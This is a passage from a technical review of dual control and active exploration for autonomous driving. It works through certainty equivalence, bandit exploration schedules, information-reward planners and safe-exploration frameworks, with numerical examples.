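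The same exact calculation is infeasible for a real drive. With five possible actions and two possible responses at each step, a plan of 15 steps has $10^{15}$ possible histories, and the calculation alternates between nested maximisations over actions and expectations over responses. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) notes that exact solutions are feasible only for very small problems with discrete states and actions.

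Continuous problems become difficult almost immediately. Klenske and Hennig illustrate this with a controller that tries to bring a number $x$ to zero by choosing a push $u$. In a simplified version, the next value is $x + gu$ plus noise, and the controller doesn't know the strength $g$ of its own push. Its belief about $g$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. *Certainty equivalence* means acting as if the current estimate were true, which gives $u = -x/\mu$. A cautious controller minimises the expected squared error of the next step, which gives

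$$u = -\frac{\mu x}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Take $x = 1$, $\mu = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 9$ and noise with variance 1. The certainty-equivalent push is −1. Leaving noise aside, its expected squared error is 9, compared with 1 for doing nothing, but it happens to cut the variance of the belief from 9 to 0.9. The cautious push is only −0.1. Its expected squared error is 0.9, but it reduces the variance only to 8.3. The cautious controller pushes less when it is more uncertain, and smaller pushes teach it less, which engineers call the turn-off phenomenon.

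The cautious controller is optimal when only one step remains, so a plan includes probing only if it has at least two steps. Even with two steps, the expected cost has no closed form. Klenske and Hennig estimated it by random sampling and found that the best first push was nonzero, in either direction. Without a push, the controller would have learned nothing about $g$.

### When acting on the estimate is enough

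Certainty equivalence takes much less computation, and it is sometimes optimal, as in the standard problem of control engineering, where the dynamics are linear and known, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts how Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controls cannot affect the uncertainty of the estimate. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" part, and a system in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though the controls affect the uncertainty.

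Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, explain how that can happen. In their model a controller observes $y = \theta u + \text{noise}$, so a larger input $u$ reveals more about $\theta$. Let the belief have mean $m$ and variance $P$. An input that reduces the variance by $\eta$ also moves the mean by a random amount whose variance is $\eta$. If the later cost is $m^2 + P$, the expected rise in $m^2$ exactly cancels the fall in $P$, so learning has no effect on the expected later cost. If the later cost is $P$ alone, learning reduces it and probing pays. For a smooth cost $J(m,P)$, and under mild conditions, the cancellation is complete exactly when

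$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}.$$

Certainty equivalence is then optimal at that step if it also minimises the immediate cost. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson show this for a single step of the recursion, not for a whole plan.

The merging problem doesn't meet these conditions. A certainty-equivalent car that assigned a probability of 0.7 to "courteous" would treat the driver as courteous and merge ahead. Its expected payoff would be −0.2, compared with 1 for merging behind.

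A few dual control problems have explicit solutions. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) solved one in which an adversary picks both the disturbances and the unknown parameters of a linear system with a single input. The optimal controller explores at first and becomes certainty-equivalent once it has collected enough data.

### Explicit and implicit methods

Everyone else has to approximate. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, divide the approximations into two families. *Explicit* dual control adds a separate reward for information to the planner's score, usually

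$$\text{expected payoff} + \lambda \times \text{expected information gain}.$$

Sadigh and colleagues' planner works this way. *Implicit* dual control instead approximates the Bellman recursion itself, for example by considering only a few possible responses over a short horizon. Probing then arises from the plan. Zhu and colleagues' planner is implicit, as is Hu and Fisac's own.

An explicit method is easier to build, but somebody has to choose $\lambda$. In the merging example, where each nudge reduces the reward by 0.2, a planner that looks one nudge ahead will probe if $\lambda$ is above about 0.36 per bit, which compensates for its short horizon. But if merging behind were worth 5, no response could make merging ahead the better choice. With $\lambda = 1$, the planner would still nudge, losing 0.2 in reward to gain 0.28 bits it cannot use.

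An implicit method avoids that waste, but how well it works depends on the approximation. If it looked only one nudge ahead, it would not probe here at all. Klenske and Hennig extended a 1973 method designed to take more of the future into account. The controller first plans a path as if its estimates were true. It then calculates how small departures from that path would change later losses, including the loss from remaining uncertain. Finally, it searches numerically for the best immediate action, and it repeats the calculation at the next step.

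### Schedules

A schedule avoids most of this computation by fixing a rule for when to explore. Most of the theory comes from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. In driving, the options might be merging assertively or deferentially, used many times with similar drivers. *Regret* is the total reward the learner can expect to lose compared with always choosing the best option.

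The simplest schedule is to explore for a while and then commit. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) calculates the regret of this schedule for two options whose rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1. The learner knows the number of steps $T$ in advance, and the average rewards differ by $\Delta$. For large $T$, the lowest achievable regret is a constant times $\log(T)/\Delta$, and the constant depends on the kind of strategy. The numbers in brackets are this leading term for $T = 10{,}000$ and $\Delta = 0.5$.

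| Strategy | Learner knows $\Delta$ | Learner doesn't know $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Explore for a fixed time, then commit | 4 (74) | No suitable length exists |
| Explore until the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 1 (18) | 4 (74) |
| Mix exploring and exploiting throughout | 1/2 (9) | 2 (37) |

Stopping exploration when the evidence is strong, instead of after a fixed time, cuts regret by a factor of four because easy cases end sooner. Never committing halves the remaining regret, because a learner that has committed to an option can't reconsider if it performs poorly. The factor of two depends on what counts as exploring. Garivier and colleagues require the learner to alternate strictly between the options until it commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that without some such restriction, a strategy that never stops exploring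 would also qualify as explore-then-commit.

One well-known strategy mixes the two throughout by always picking the option with the highest score. An option's score is its average reward so far plus $\sqrt{2\log t/\tau}$, where $t$ is the current step and $\tau$ is the number of times the learner has tried the option. The second term is a bonus that gradually grows while an option goes untried, until the learner tries it again.

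Exploring at random with a falling probability also keeps exploration small. If the probability at step $t$ is $k/t$, the expected number of exploratory steps by time $T$ is $k(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T)$, which grows like $k\log T$. The constant $k$ has to be large enough for the learner to detect the difference between the options, or the learner will too often settle on the worse one.

*Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Vakili, Liu and Zhao, 2011) removes the randomness from when to explore. In exploration steps the learner tries all $N$ options in turn, and in exploitation steps it picks the one with the best average reward. It explores at step $t$ whenever it has made fewer than $N\lceil w\log t\rceil$ exploratory steps. If the learner knows some positive lower bound on the difference between the best option and the second best, which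 determines how large $w$ must be, regret grows logarithmically, the slowest rate possible, for any rewards without heavy tails. Without that knowledge, exploring slightly more brings regret arbitrarily close to logarithmic growth.

For example, suppose there are two options, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the difference between the options is known to be more than 0.9. Then $w = 10$ is enough, and the learner explores on 140 of the first 1,000 steps, 186 of the first 10,000 and 278 of the first million. If it instead split its time equally, as Wang, Lyu and Dolan did with five seconds of watching and five of probing, it would explore on 500,000 of the first million steps. Exploring for any constant share of the time makes regret grow in proportion to time, because the learner keeps exploring after it knows which option is better.

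### Drifting traits

That argument assumes the trait stays the same. Suppose instead that a driver switches between courteous and pushy with probability 0.05 at each step. After two yields, the car's belief in "courteous" is 0.94. Without new evidence, that belief drifts back towards 0.5 and falls below the threshold for merging ahead within five steps. As long as the car still has merging decisions to make, it will need fresh evidence about as often in the hundredth minute as in the first, so a steady rate of probing can be justified. The right rate depends on how fast the trait changes and how much the car would lose by acting on stale information.

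A driver's behaviour can change while what the learner needs to know stays the same. *Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits via Adaptive Arm Sequencing Rules* (2019) studies options whose rewards move between states even when the learner isn't using them. Its learner explores and exploits in blocks, each four times as long as the previous block of its kind, and sticks to the option with the best average during each exploitation block. Long blocks make sense if the pattern of change is stable, because the learner is estimating a long-run average. They would suit a car learning how a moody driver behaves overall, but not one tracking the driver's current mood.

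### Short encounters and probes that can't be undone

Results for large $T$ offer little guidance for an encounter that lasts a few seconds. A probe is useful only for later decisions, so it becomes less valuable as fewer of them remain, and at the last step a planner has no reason to learn anything. In the merging example with a penalty of 0.2 per nudge, the car should start probing if it has time for two nudges before the lane ends, but merge behind immediately if it has time for only one. Similarly, in bandit theory, Garivier and colleagues note that when $T\Delta^2$ is at most 1, as with nine decisions and a difference of 0.3, a learner who knows $\Delta$ might as well pick an option at random and stick with it.

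Bandit theory also assumes that a bad choice affects only the immediate reward and that the learner faces the same options next time. Klenske and Hennig contrast this with a single, continuing trial, in which the controller can't count on returning to a familiar state and must explore carefully to avoid disaster.

In a repeated game, a probe can destroy the cooperation it was meant to investigate. Two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Each round's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's. The learner's partner either always cooperates, or cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects forever. The two kinds of partner behave identically as long as the learner cooperates, which earns the learner a total of 30. A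 single defection reveals which kind the partner is. If the partner always cooperates, the learner can keep defecting for a total of 50. Otherwise the partner defects from then on, and the learner's total is only 14. The probe is worthwhile only if the learner thinks the probability that the partner always cooperates is above 0.44. Learning the partner's type without having to defect would always help, because the learner could then keep cooperating with the unforgiving partner and get 30.

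On the road, the irreversible outcome is a crash. If a crash is a loss of 1,000 on the scale of the merging example, a nudge with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one has an expected loss of 0.1, equal to the value of a single nudge. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss per nudge is 1, more than two nudges are worth. These expected losses are only as accurate as the estimated probabilities, which is a reason to set safety requirements separately instead of trading them against information.

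### A probing bonus that fades

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, combined an explicit information bonus with a schedule. A leader and a follower play the same Stackelberg game many times. The follower's replies obey the Boltzmann model, and its cost function contains an unknown parameter $\theta$. After each round, the leader re-estimates $\theta$ by finding the value that makes all the replies so far most likely. It then chooses the action $u$ that minimises

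$$\mathcal{J}(u \mid \hat\theta) - \rho_t\, \mathcal{H}(u \mid \hat\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the leader's expected cost if its estimate $\hat\theta$ is right. $\mathcal{H}$ summarises the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the follower's replies change with $\theta$. The weight $\rho_t$ falls towards zero over time. In the version they recommend, it also drops almost to zero in any round after the estimate has barely moved.

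The paper proves that the leader's estimate converges to the true parameter. When both players have quadratic costs and some further conditions hold, the leader's action also converges to the one it would choose if it knew the parameter. But the proof assumes that any two values of $\theta$ lead to different replies whatever the leader does, which excludes the traps described earlier, such as the price at which both kinds of demand look the same. Under that assumption, the convergence proof doesn't rely on the bonus. It also uses a law of large numbers for independent observations, although the leader's choices depend on earlier replies, so a complete proof would need a version that allows for this dependence.

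The bonus sped up learning in simulations by Chen, Lei and colleagues, who ran a 100-round game with three unknown parameters 300 times. By round 20, the estimates varied much less with the bonus than without it, and the leader's early actions were generally closer to the ideal. Later, both methods did about equally well. The researchers leave a theory of performance over a limited number of rounds for future work, so the evidence for short encounters comes from this one simulated game. The bonus had a starting weight of 40 million in that game, but the size of such a weight is meaningful only relative to the units of the costs and parameters, so it has to be tuned for each problem.

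### Exploring only with a safe way back

Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, treat exploration as a separate decision that must pass a series of checks. The robot starts with a range of possible values for each unknown parameter and plans a backup path that is safe for all of them. It then generates informative detours of different lengths, each of which must rejoin the backup path. The planner rejects any detour that could violate a safety constraint for some possible parameter value or disturbance, or that would push the total mission cost over the user's budget. From the rest, it picks the detour with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, with a penalty for length. If none remains, the robot follows the backup path. After each detour, the robot narrows the parameter ranges and plans a new backup.

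Naveed and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and within budget, provided that the first backup path fits the budget and the robot can track its plans. They also assume that the robot's position and motion are known perfectly, that disturbances have a known limit, and that narrowing the parameter ranges never makes the backup path use more of the budget.

One simulation tested a planner on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose air resistance was unknown. The budget was 110% of the cost of a conservative flight that learned nothing. With one unknown drag coefficient, a six-second detour helped shrink the range of possible values by 88%, and the whole mission cost 82.5% as much as the conservative flight. With two unknown coefficients in a narrow corridor, the planner had to reject many detours as unsafe. The ranges shrank by 34% and 89%, and the mission cost 81.3% as much as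 the conservative flight. An ordinary flight with passive learning might have achieved some of these savings, but the comparison did not include one.

The guarantee covers safety and the budget, but not the value of the information. Naveed and colleagues leave the link between lower uncertainty and better performance to future work. In the merging example, such a planner with enough budget would approve a safe nudge even if merging behind had a reward of 5, so the budget limits wasteful probing but doesn't prevent it. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a racing car with unknown tyre grip, using random sampling to check that the probability of a safety violation is low enough. Tyre grip, like air resistance, is constant in their model. To use the method with another driver, a car would need reliable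 limits on how that driver might respond to a nudge, and a backup path that stays safe even if the driver closes the gap.

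## Simulations: adding a reward for information

The most direct way to make an automated car probe is to reward it for gaining information, as Sadigh and colleagues do. Most earlier planners for similar problems learned passively and acted on the current estimate. Sadigh and colleagues claim that their method produces better estimates of the driver, but they don't claim that it comes closer to solving the full dual control problem.

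### From a plan to a probe

After every response, the planner updates its belief about the driver using Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model. To evaluate a plan, it works out how each type of driver would respond, assuming that the driver knows the car's next few moves and chooses the best reply to them. This makes the car the leader in a Stackelberg game, as *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* also describes it. The assumption leaves out drivers who try to influence the car in return.

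The planner then calculates what the car would believe after each of those replies. The reward for information at each step is the fall in entropy during that step. Over a plan of $N$ steps the intermediate entropies cancel, so only the first and last beliefs matter. With the driving goal included, the planner looks for the plan $c$ that maximises

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\Big[H(b) - H(b_N^\theta) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}\big(c, a^*_\theta(c)\big)\Big].$$

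Here $a^*_\theta(c)$ is the best reply of a driver with trait $\theta$, and $b_N^\theta$ is the belief the car would hold after seeing that reply. The term $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions.

The planner therefore predicts that the other agent will reply optimally but treats the replies it observes as noisy, so it can overestimate how much it will learn. In the earlier example with courteous and pushy drivers, a second nudge after the driver has yielded once provides an expected 0.18 bits of information. A planner that expected every courteous driver to slow and every pushy one to refuse would predict 0.26 bits.

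A plan consists of continuous steering and acceleration commands, so the planner can't try them all. It calculates how the score would change if it altered each command slightly, and follows that slope to a better plan. Altering a command changes the score directly, but it also changes the driver's reply. The planner finds this indirect effect from the fact that, at the best reply, the slope of the driver's utility is zero. The slope must still be zero after the car changes its plan and the driver adjusts, which gives

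$$\frac{d a^*_\theta}{d c} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 U_\theta}{\partial a^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 U_\theta}{\partial a\,\partial c}.$$

Suppose the car nudges by an amount $c$ and the driver changes speed by $a$, with utility $-a^2 - w(a+c)^2$. The first term penalises changes in speed, and the second rewards slowing to make room, with a weight $w$ that is higher for drivers who pay more attention to collisions. The formula gives a slope of $-w/(1+w)$, so an attentive driver with $w = 4$ slows by 0.8 for each unit of nudge, and a distracted one with $w = 0.25$ slows by 0.2. Doubling the nudge doubles the difference between their responses, so the reward for information is higher for larger nudges, and only the driving goal limits their size.

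The search finds a plan that is better than its close neighbours but may not be the best overall. In this example, nudging slightly towards the driver is exactly as informative as moving slightly away. The slope of the information reward is therefore zero at no nudge, so the information reward would not move a search that started there.

### Nudging, braking and inching forward

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on the simulated attentive and distracted drivers, whose utility functions they adapted from demonstrations in a driving simulator. A passive car planned only to avoid collisions and updated its belief about the driver from whatever happened. An active car also had the reward for information in its objective.

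In the first scenario, the two cars drove in neighbouring motorway lanes. The passive car kept to its lane, while the active car nudged into the driver's lane. An attentive driver would slow down or speed up to avoid it, while a distracted one might carry on and get closer. In the second scenario, the driver was behind the automated car. The passive car drove straight on, while the active car slowed down to find out whether the driver would keep a safe distance. The third scenario was an intersection, where the passive car stayed still and the active car inched forward. Only an attentive driver would slow down for it.

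The active car formed a more accurate belief in every case, and the passive car sometimes mistook one type of driver for the other. The two types also tended to behave more differently around the active car, especially when it braked or inched into the intersection. These results are good evidence that the planner finds informative actions when its model of the driver is right, but weaker evidence that cars need a reward for information, because the passive car had no destination. A car with the goal of crossing the intersection would have moved forward at some point and learned something by doing so.

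The comparison also measured beliefs rather than how well the car drove. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also analyses the car's actual driving reward and reports that active information gathering improves efficiency. It examines how the car's behaviour changes with its starting position, and extends the method from driving style to a driver's intentions.

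*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes a simulation of this last kind, in which a driver beside the automated car may or may not want to move into its lane. A passive car stays alongside and learns slowly, because the driver's small changes of speed and position could mean several things. The active car slows and shifts away to make room. A driver who wants to merge then starts merging, which reveals the intention and lets them finish sooner, even though the car has no reward for helping. A probe can therefore help the other driver, and one that does avoids much of the annoyance that a nudge might cause.

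### Setting the weight

Sadigh and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ by experiment. They applied it to the driving goal, so a larger value means less probing. Sadigh later applied it to the reward for information instead, so a larger value means more probing. Neither version gives a rule for choosing $\lambda$, but both refer to existing methods for adapting it over time.

Collision avoidance is only another term in this weighted sum. Sadigh reports that the driving goal itself sometimes led the car off the road, dangerously close to the other vehicle, and even into collisions. Adding a second goal to the sum makes it harder to predict what the car will give up.

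### Plentiful but useless information

Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, object that a reward for information doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones. In their model, the hidden trait is the other driver's *altruism* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. The driver gives weight $\alpha$ to the autonomous car's reward and $1-\alpha$ to their own, and responds to the car's action with the action that maximizes this weighted sum.

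Their example of useless information has two actions. One gives the car a reward of 5 if $\alpha$ is above 5/12 and −2 otherwise, and the other gives 1 if $\alpha$ is above 5/6 and 0 otherwise. If every value of $\alpha$ is equally likely, the second action has an expected information gain of 0.45 *nats* (the unit of information when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Suppose the car tries the first action and gets 5. It then knows that $\alpha$ is above 5/12 and can get 5 every time by repeating that action, so it has no use for the second. Yet the expected information gain from the second action rises to 0.60 nats, because it would split the remaining range more evenly.

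Geary and colleagues say that a reward has *information sufficiency* if its encouragement to explore diminishes as further information stops being useful. Their proposed replacement is *expected reward gain*. For a belief $b$, they add up the car's expected reward from every available action,

$$F(b) = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim b}[R(c,\alpha)],$$

and use $\lambda\,|F(b_{\text{new}}) - F(b)|$ as the bonus, averaged over the possible responses. In the example, this bonus for the second action falls from 1.25 to 0.41 once the car knows it can get 5.

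The information now has no value, so 0.41 is still too high. But neither bonus would change the car's choice here, because with $\lambda = 1$ the second action's total is 0.88 with information gain and 0.69 with expected reward gain, both far below 5. The example shows a flaw in information gain, but the flaw causes wasteful probing only when the weight is large or the useful alternatives are close in value.

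### A lane change with three choices

The main test is a lane change in which the automated car can merge ahead of the other driver, merge behind, or explore, for example by signalling or nudging. The driver can give way or stay ahead. In each pair in the table, the car's reward comes first and the driver's second.

| Car's action | Driver gives way | Driver stays ahead | Altruism needed to give way |
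|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 3, −2 | −10, 3 | Above 0.28 |
| Merge behind | 0, −2 | 1, 3 | Never gives way |
| Explore | 2, 0 | −1, 3 | Above 0.50 |

When the car merges ahead, the driver scores $-2(1-\alpha) + 3\alpha$ for giving way and $3(1-\alpha) - 10\alpha$ for staying ahead. These scores are equal at the first threshold, $\alpha = 5/18$, or about 0.28. With a uniform belief over altruism, merging ahead therefore gives the car a reward of 3 with probability 13/18 and −10 with probability 5/18, an average of −0.61. The next table adds each bonus with $\lambda = 1$.

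| Car's action | Expected reward | Information gain | Total | Expected reward gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | −0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 | 6.05 | 5.44 |
| Merge behind | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Explore | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 5.11 | 5.61 |

Without a bonus, the car merges behind. It then learns nothing, because every type of driver stays ahead. Either bonus makes exploring the best choice, but information gain does so only narrowly. Its weight has to be above 0.72, and if we doubled every reward in the matrix, a weight of 1 would no longer be enough. Expected reward gain would double along with the rewards, which is its clearest advantage.

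Geary and colleagues simulated the lane change with a selfish driver (altruism 0.2) and an altruistic one (0.9). The car chose among the three actions and used the method of Sadigh and colleagues to plan its movements 1.2 seconds ahead. It had to judge from the other car's movements whether the driver was giving way. Each run lasted 30 steps of 0.2 seconds.

| Bonus | Altruism 0.2 | Altruism 0.9 |
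|---|---|---|
| None | Merges behind at once | Merges behind at once |
| Information gain | Explores, then merges behind | Explores and the driver gives way, but the car merges behind |
| Expected reward gain | Explores, tries to merge ahead, explores again, then merges behind | Explores for longer, then merges ahead |

Only the car with expected reward gain achieved the best available outcome with each driver, merging behind the selfish one and ahead of the altruistic one.

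### Why merge behind a driver who gives way?

In the strangest result, the car explored, saw the driver give way and merged behind anyway. Geary and colleagues explain that as the car learned more, its information bonus fell by more than its expected reward from exploring rose. The sum of the two then dropped below 1, the reward for merging behind.

Their matrix implies the opposite. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver's altruism is above 0.5, which rises as the driver appears to give way. Exploring has an expected reward of $2p - (1-p)$, or $3p - 1$. Its information gain is the entropy of a two-way split with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The table gives the totals with $\lambda = 1$.

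| $p$ | Explore | Merge ahead | Merge behind | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.87 | −0.70 | 1 | Merge behind |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | −0.02 | 1 | Explore |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.64 | 1 | Explore |
| 0.7 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 1 | Explore |
| 0.9 | 2.03 | 2.49 | 1 | Merge ahead |

As evidence of yielding builds up, exploring becomes more attractive. At $p = 0.6$, merging behind would beat exploring only if the bonus were below 0.2, but it is 0.67. Once $p$ passes two thirds, exploring beats merging behind even without a bonus. From about $p = 0.80$, merging ahead is the best choice.

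Something outside this calculation must therefore have caused the result, perhaps the way the car interpreted the driver's movements. If a driver who was about to give way at first seemed to be staying ahead, a drop in $p$ from 0.5 to just below 0.44 would be enough to make the car merge behind and stop learning. A bug or a different way of calculating the bonus could also explain the result.

This weakens the case against information gain. By the same arithmetic, the car with expected reward gain switches from exploring to merging ahead at almost the same point, also about $p = 0.80$. Based on the matrix alone, both cars should merge ahead of the altruistic driver. A lack of information sufficiency should also make a car explore too much, but the car with information gain stopped exploring too soon.

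### What expected reward gain rewards

With the selfish driver, the car using expected reward gain tried to merge ahead after its exploration had suggested that the driver's altruism was below 0.5. Geary and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method, because a driver with altruism between 0.28 and 0.5 would refuse a nudge but yield to a real attempt, and the car can find such a driver only by trying to merge ahead.

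The attempt is also a bad bet. Once the car knows that altruism is below 0.5, an attempt pays 3 with probability 4/9 and −10 with probability 5/9, an average of −4.22. The bonus of 6.42 raises its total to 2.20, which ranks it above merging behind. But learning that the driver will yield improves each later decision by only 2, from 1 to 3, so the information is worth an average of 0.89 per later decision. The car would need six more decisions with the same driver to recover the expected loss from one attempt, and it won't get them if −10 stands for a crash.

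The bonus is so large because it adds up how much the expected reward of every action changes, in either direction. Finding out that merging ahead would be a disaster counts as a gain, even if the car wasn't going to merge ahead. The total also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the list includes merging ahead twice, at two speeds with the same rewards. The car's options are no better than before, but the bonus for exploring rises from 5.11 to 8.72 and the bonus for merging ahead from 6.05 to 11.27. The car would skip exploring and try to merge ahead at once.

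*Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* states a better target, which is to reduce uncertainty "just enough to make a decision". The value of information meets this target by counting only improvements in the action the car will choose. Suppose the car makes two decisions in a row and adds their rewards. Exploring first gives an average reward of 0.5. The car can then merge ahead for a reward of 3 if the driver gave way, or behind for 1 otherwise, which brings the average total to 2.5. Merging behind twice gives 2, and trying to merge ahead first gives an average of 1.83. The car therefore explores first without any bonus, and merges behind if the driver refuses to give way.

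### Hand-made numbers and simulated drivers

One invented matrix is enough to show that a bonus can mislead a car, but not how often this would happen on a road. The choice of payoffs can also have odd effects. For example, doubling the penalty for a failed attempt to merge ahead from 10 to 20 gives an altruistic driver more reason to spare the car, so the altruism needed to give way falls from 0.28 to 0.18. The car would then expect more drivers to yield to a more dangerous manoeuvre. The driver also gets the same payoff of 3 for staying ahead whether the car drops behind or cuts in recklessly.

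Geary and colleagues recognise that two drivers who can't communicate would not share a hand-made matrix, and propose a simpler scoring rule. A driver gets 1 for achieving their goal, −1 for an accident they are responsible for, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule both drivers may expect to lead, so the researchers make the car allow for a relatively selfish driver who also expects to go first. The resulting car explored before merging and gave way when there was a risk of conflict. But for technical reasons, the other car's path was based on the assumption that the automated car was the leader, so these experiments are a poor test of what happens when both drivers insist on going first.

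Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2021), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, found that an earlier version of the altruism model approximated human decisions more accurately than existing game-theoretic models of interactive driving. This gives some support to the model's general form, but not to the particular rewards in the lane-change matrix.

A simulated driver who follows the planner's own model is easy to learn about. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call realism and robust performance a significant challenge for game-based driving simulations in general. Sadigh proposes a way to look for failures that occur when a driver departs from the model. If the learned utility function never differs from the driver's true one by more than $\delta$, a response that is optimal under the true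 function can score up to $2\delta$ below the optimum under the learned one. The method searches all responses within that margin for the one that is worst for the car. In one example, a small departure from the predicted path puts the car at risk of a collision.

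## Simulations: five seconds of watching, five seconds of probing

A planner with a reward for information decides at every step whether to probe. The method Wang, Lyu and Dolan presented at a robotics conference in May 2023 fixes the timing in advance. Their car watches the other driver for five seconds, probes for five, and repeats. Once it has a good enough estimate of the driver's hidden trait, it stops probing and uses the estimate to influence where that driver goes.

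Both simulations started with a human driver behind the automated car. In each, the car that alternated between watching and probing ended up with a much better estimate of the driver's preferences than a car that only watched. The comparison reveals little about the schedule, though, and the simulated driver's settings change how some of the results should be interpreted.

### The belief and the objective

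The car considers 30 possible values of the trait, all equally likely at first, and updates its belief with Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model. Judging from the estimates Wang, Lyu and Dolan report, neighbouring values are about 1.2 m/s apart for desired speed and about 12 m apart for desired gap.

In a probing phase, the planner looks for the actions that would change this belief most. It measures the change by the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ with average $m = (b+b')/2$,

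$$D(b,b') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\ln\frac{b(\theta)}{m(\theta)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_\theta b'(\theta)\ln\frac{b'(\theta)}{m(\theta)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and largest when they don't overlap. It can differ a lot from the fall in entropy that Sadigh and colleagues used. Suppose the car is 80% sure that a driver is courteous, and a response makes it 80% sure that the driver is pushy. The entropy hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.19 nats. The objective therefore favors actions that might overturn the car's current belief.

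The planner looks five seconds ahead. For each possible trait value, it predicts the driver's best reply at every step and the belief that the car would then hold. The predicted driver considers only the very next moment, whereas Sadigh and colleagues assumed a driver who knows the car's next few moves. If $b_0$ is the current belief and $b_t$ the predicted belief after $t$ steps, the planner maximises the average, over the trait values, of

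$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[D(b_0,b_{t+1}) - D(b_0,b_t)\big].$$

The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in Sadigh and colleagues' entropy reward, and $D(b_0,b_0)$ is zero, so the objective reduces to $D(b_0,b_T)$, the distance between the first belief and the last. Two plans that end with the same belief score the same, even if one changes the belief in the first second and the other in the fifth.

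Wang, Lyu and Dolan state that the divergence could in theory be infinite, and they prove by induction that it stays finite here as long as no trait value starts with zero probability. The proof is unnecessary because the divergence is finite for any two beliefs. Since $m$ is at least half of $b$ and at least half of $b'$, the ratios $b/m$ and $b'/m$ are never more than 2, so each sum is at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), and so is the divergence. Nielsen (2019) gives this argument in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*. A car that went from 30 equally likely values to complete certainty would score 0.62.

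Information can add at most 0.69 to a plan's total, which also includes a safety score multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If one plan's safety score is more than $0.69/\lambda$ below another's, the planner won't choose it, however informative it is. A designer could use this limit to set $\lambda$, but Wang, Lyu and Dolan chose theirs by trial.

They suggest probing until the divergence barely changes, but give no threshold. The car then settles on a single estimate, either the most likely value or the average weighted by the belief. In the influence phase, a separate planner supplies smaller goals, and the car pursues each one in turn, assuming the estimate is exactly right. This is certainty equivalence again, so the car behaves the same way however uncertain the estimate is.

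### A driver stuck behind the car

In the first scenario, both vehicles start at 20 m/s in the slower of two lanes, 100 m apart. The driver behind prefers to drive at 25 m/s. After 50 seconds, the alternating car's most likely estimate of that preferred speed was 23.56 m/s, and the watching car's was 19.86 m/s. The watching car had picked the value on its list closest to its own speed. The alternating car's estimate was also low, although the list included a closer value of about 24.8 m/s.

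If the estimate is above a cut-off of 23 m/s, the automated car tries to move the driver into the faster lane. It finds the widest gap there and brakes as the gap approaches, which blocks the driver, who then changes lanes. The driver's speed rose by 20%, but the other vehicles had to adjust their speeds by a total of about 16 m/s each on average. The watching car did not attempt the manoeuvre because its estimate was below the cut-off. The alternating car's estimate was only just above it, and the next lower value on its list, about 22.3 m/s, would not have triggered the manoeuvre. Wang, Lyu and Dolan did not test the simpler option of moving the automated car aside, which would have let the driver speed up and shown how fast they wanted to go.

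They blame the watching car's error on the trap described earlier, in which a driver held back by the car appears to prefer the car's speed. The simulated driver's equations show how far this explanation goes. The driver follows the *intelligent driver model*, a standard formula for how one car follows another:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right].$$

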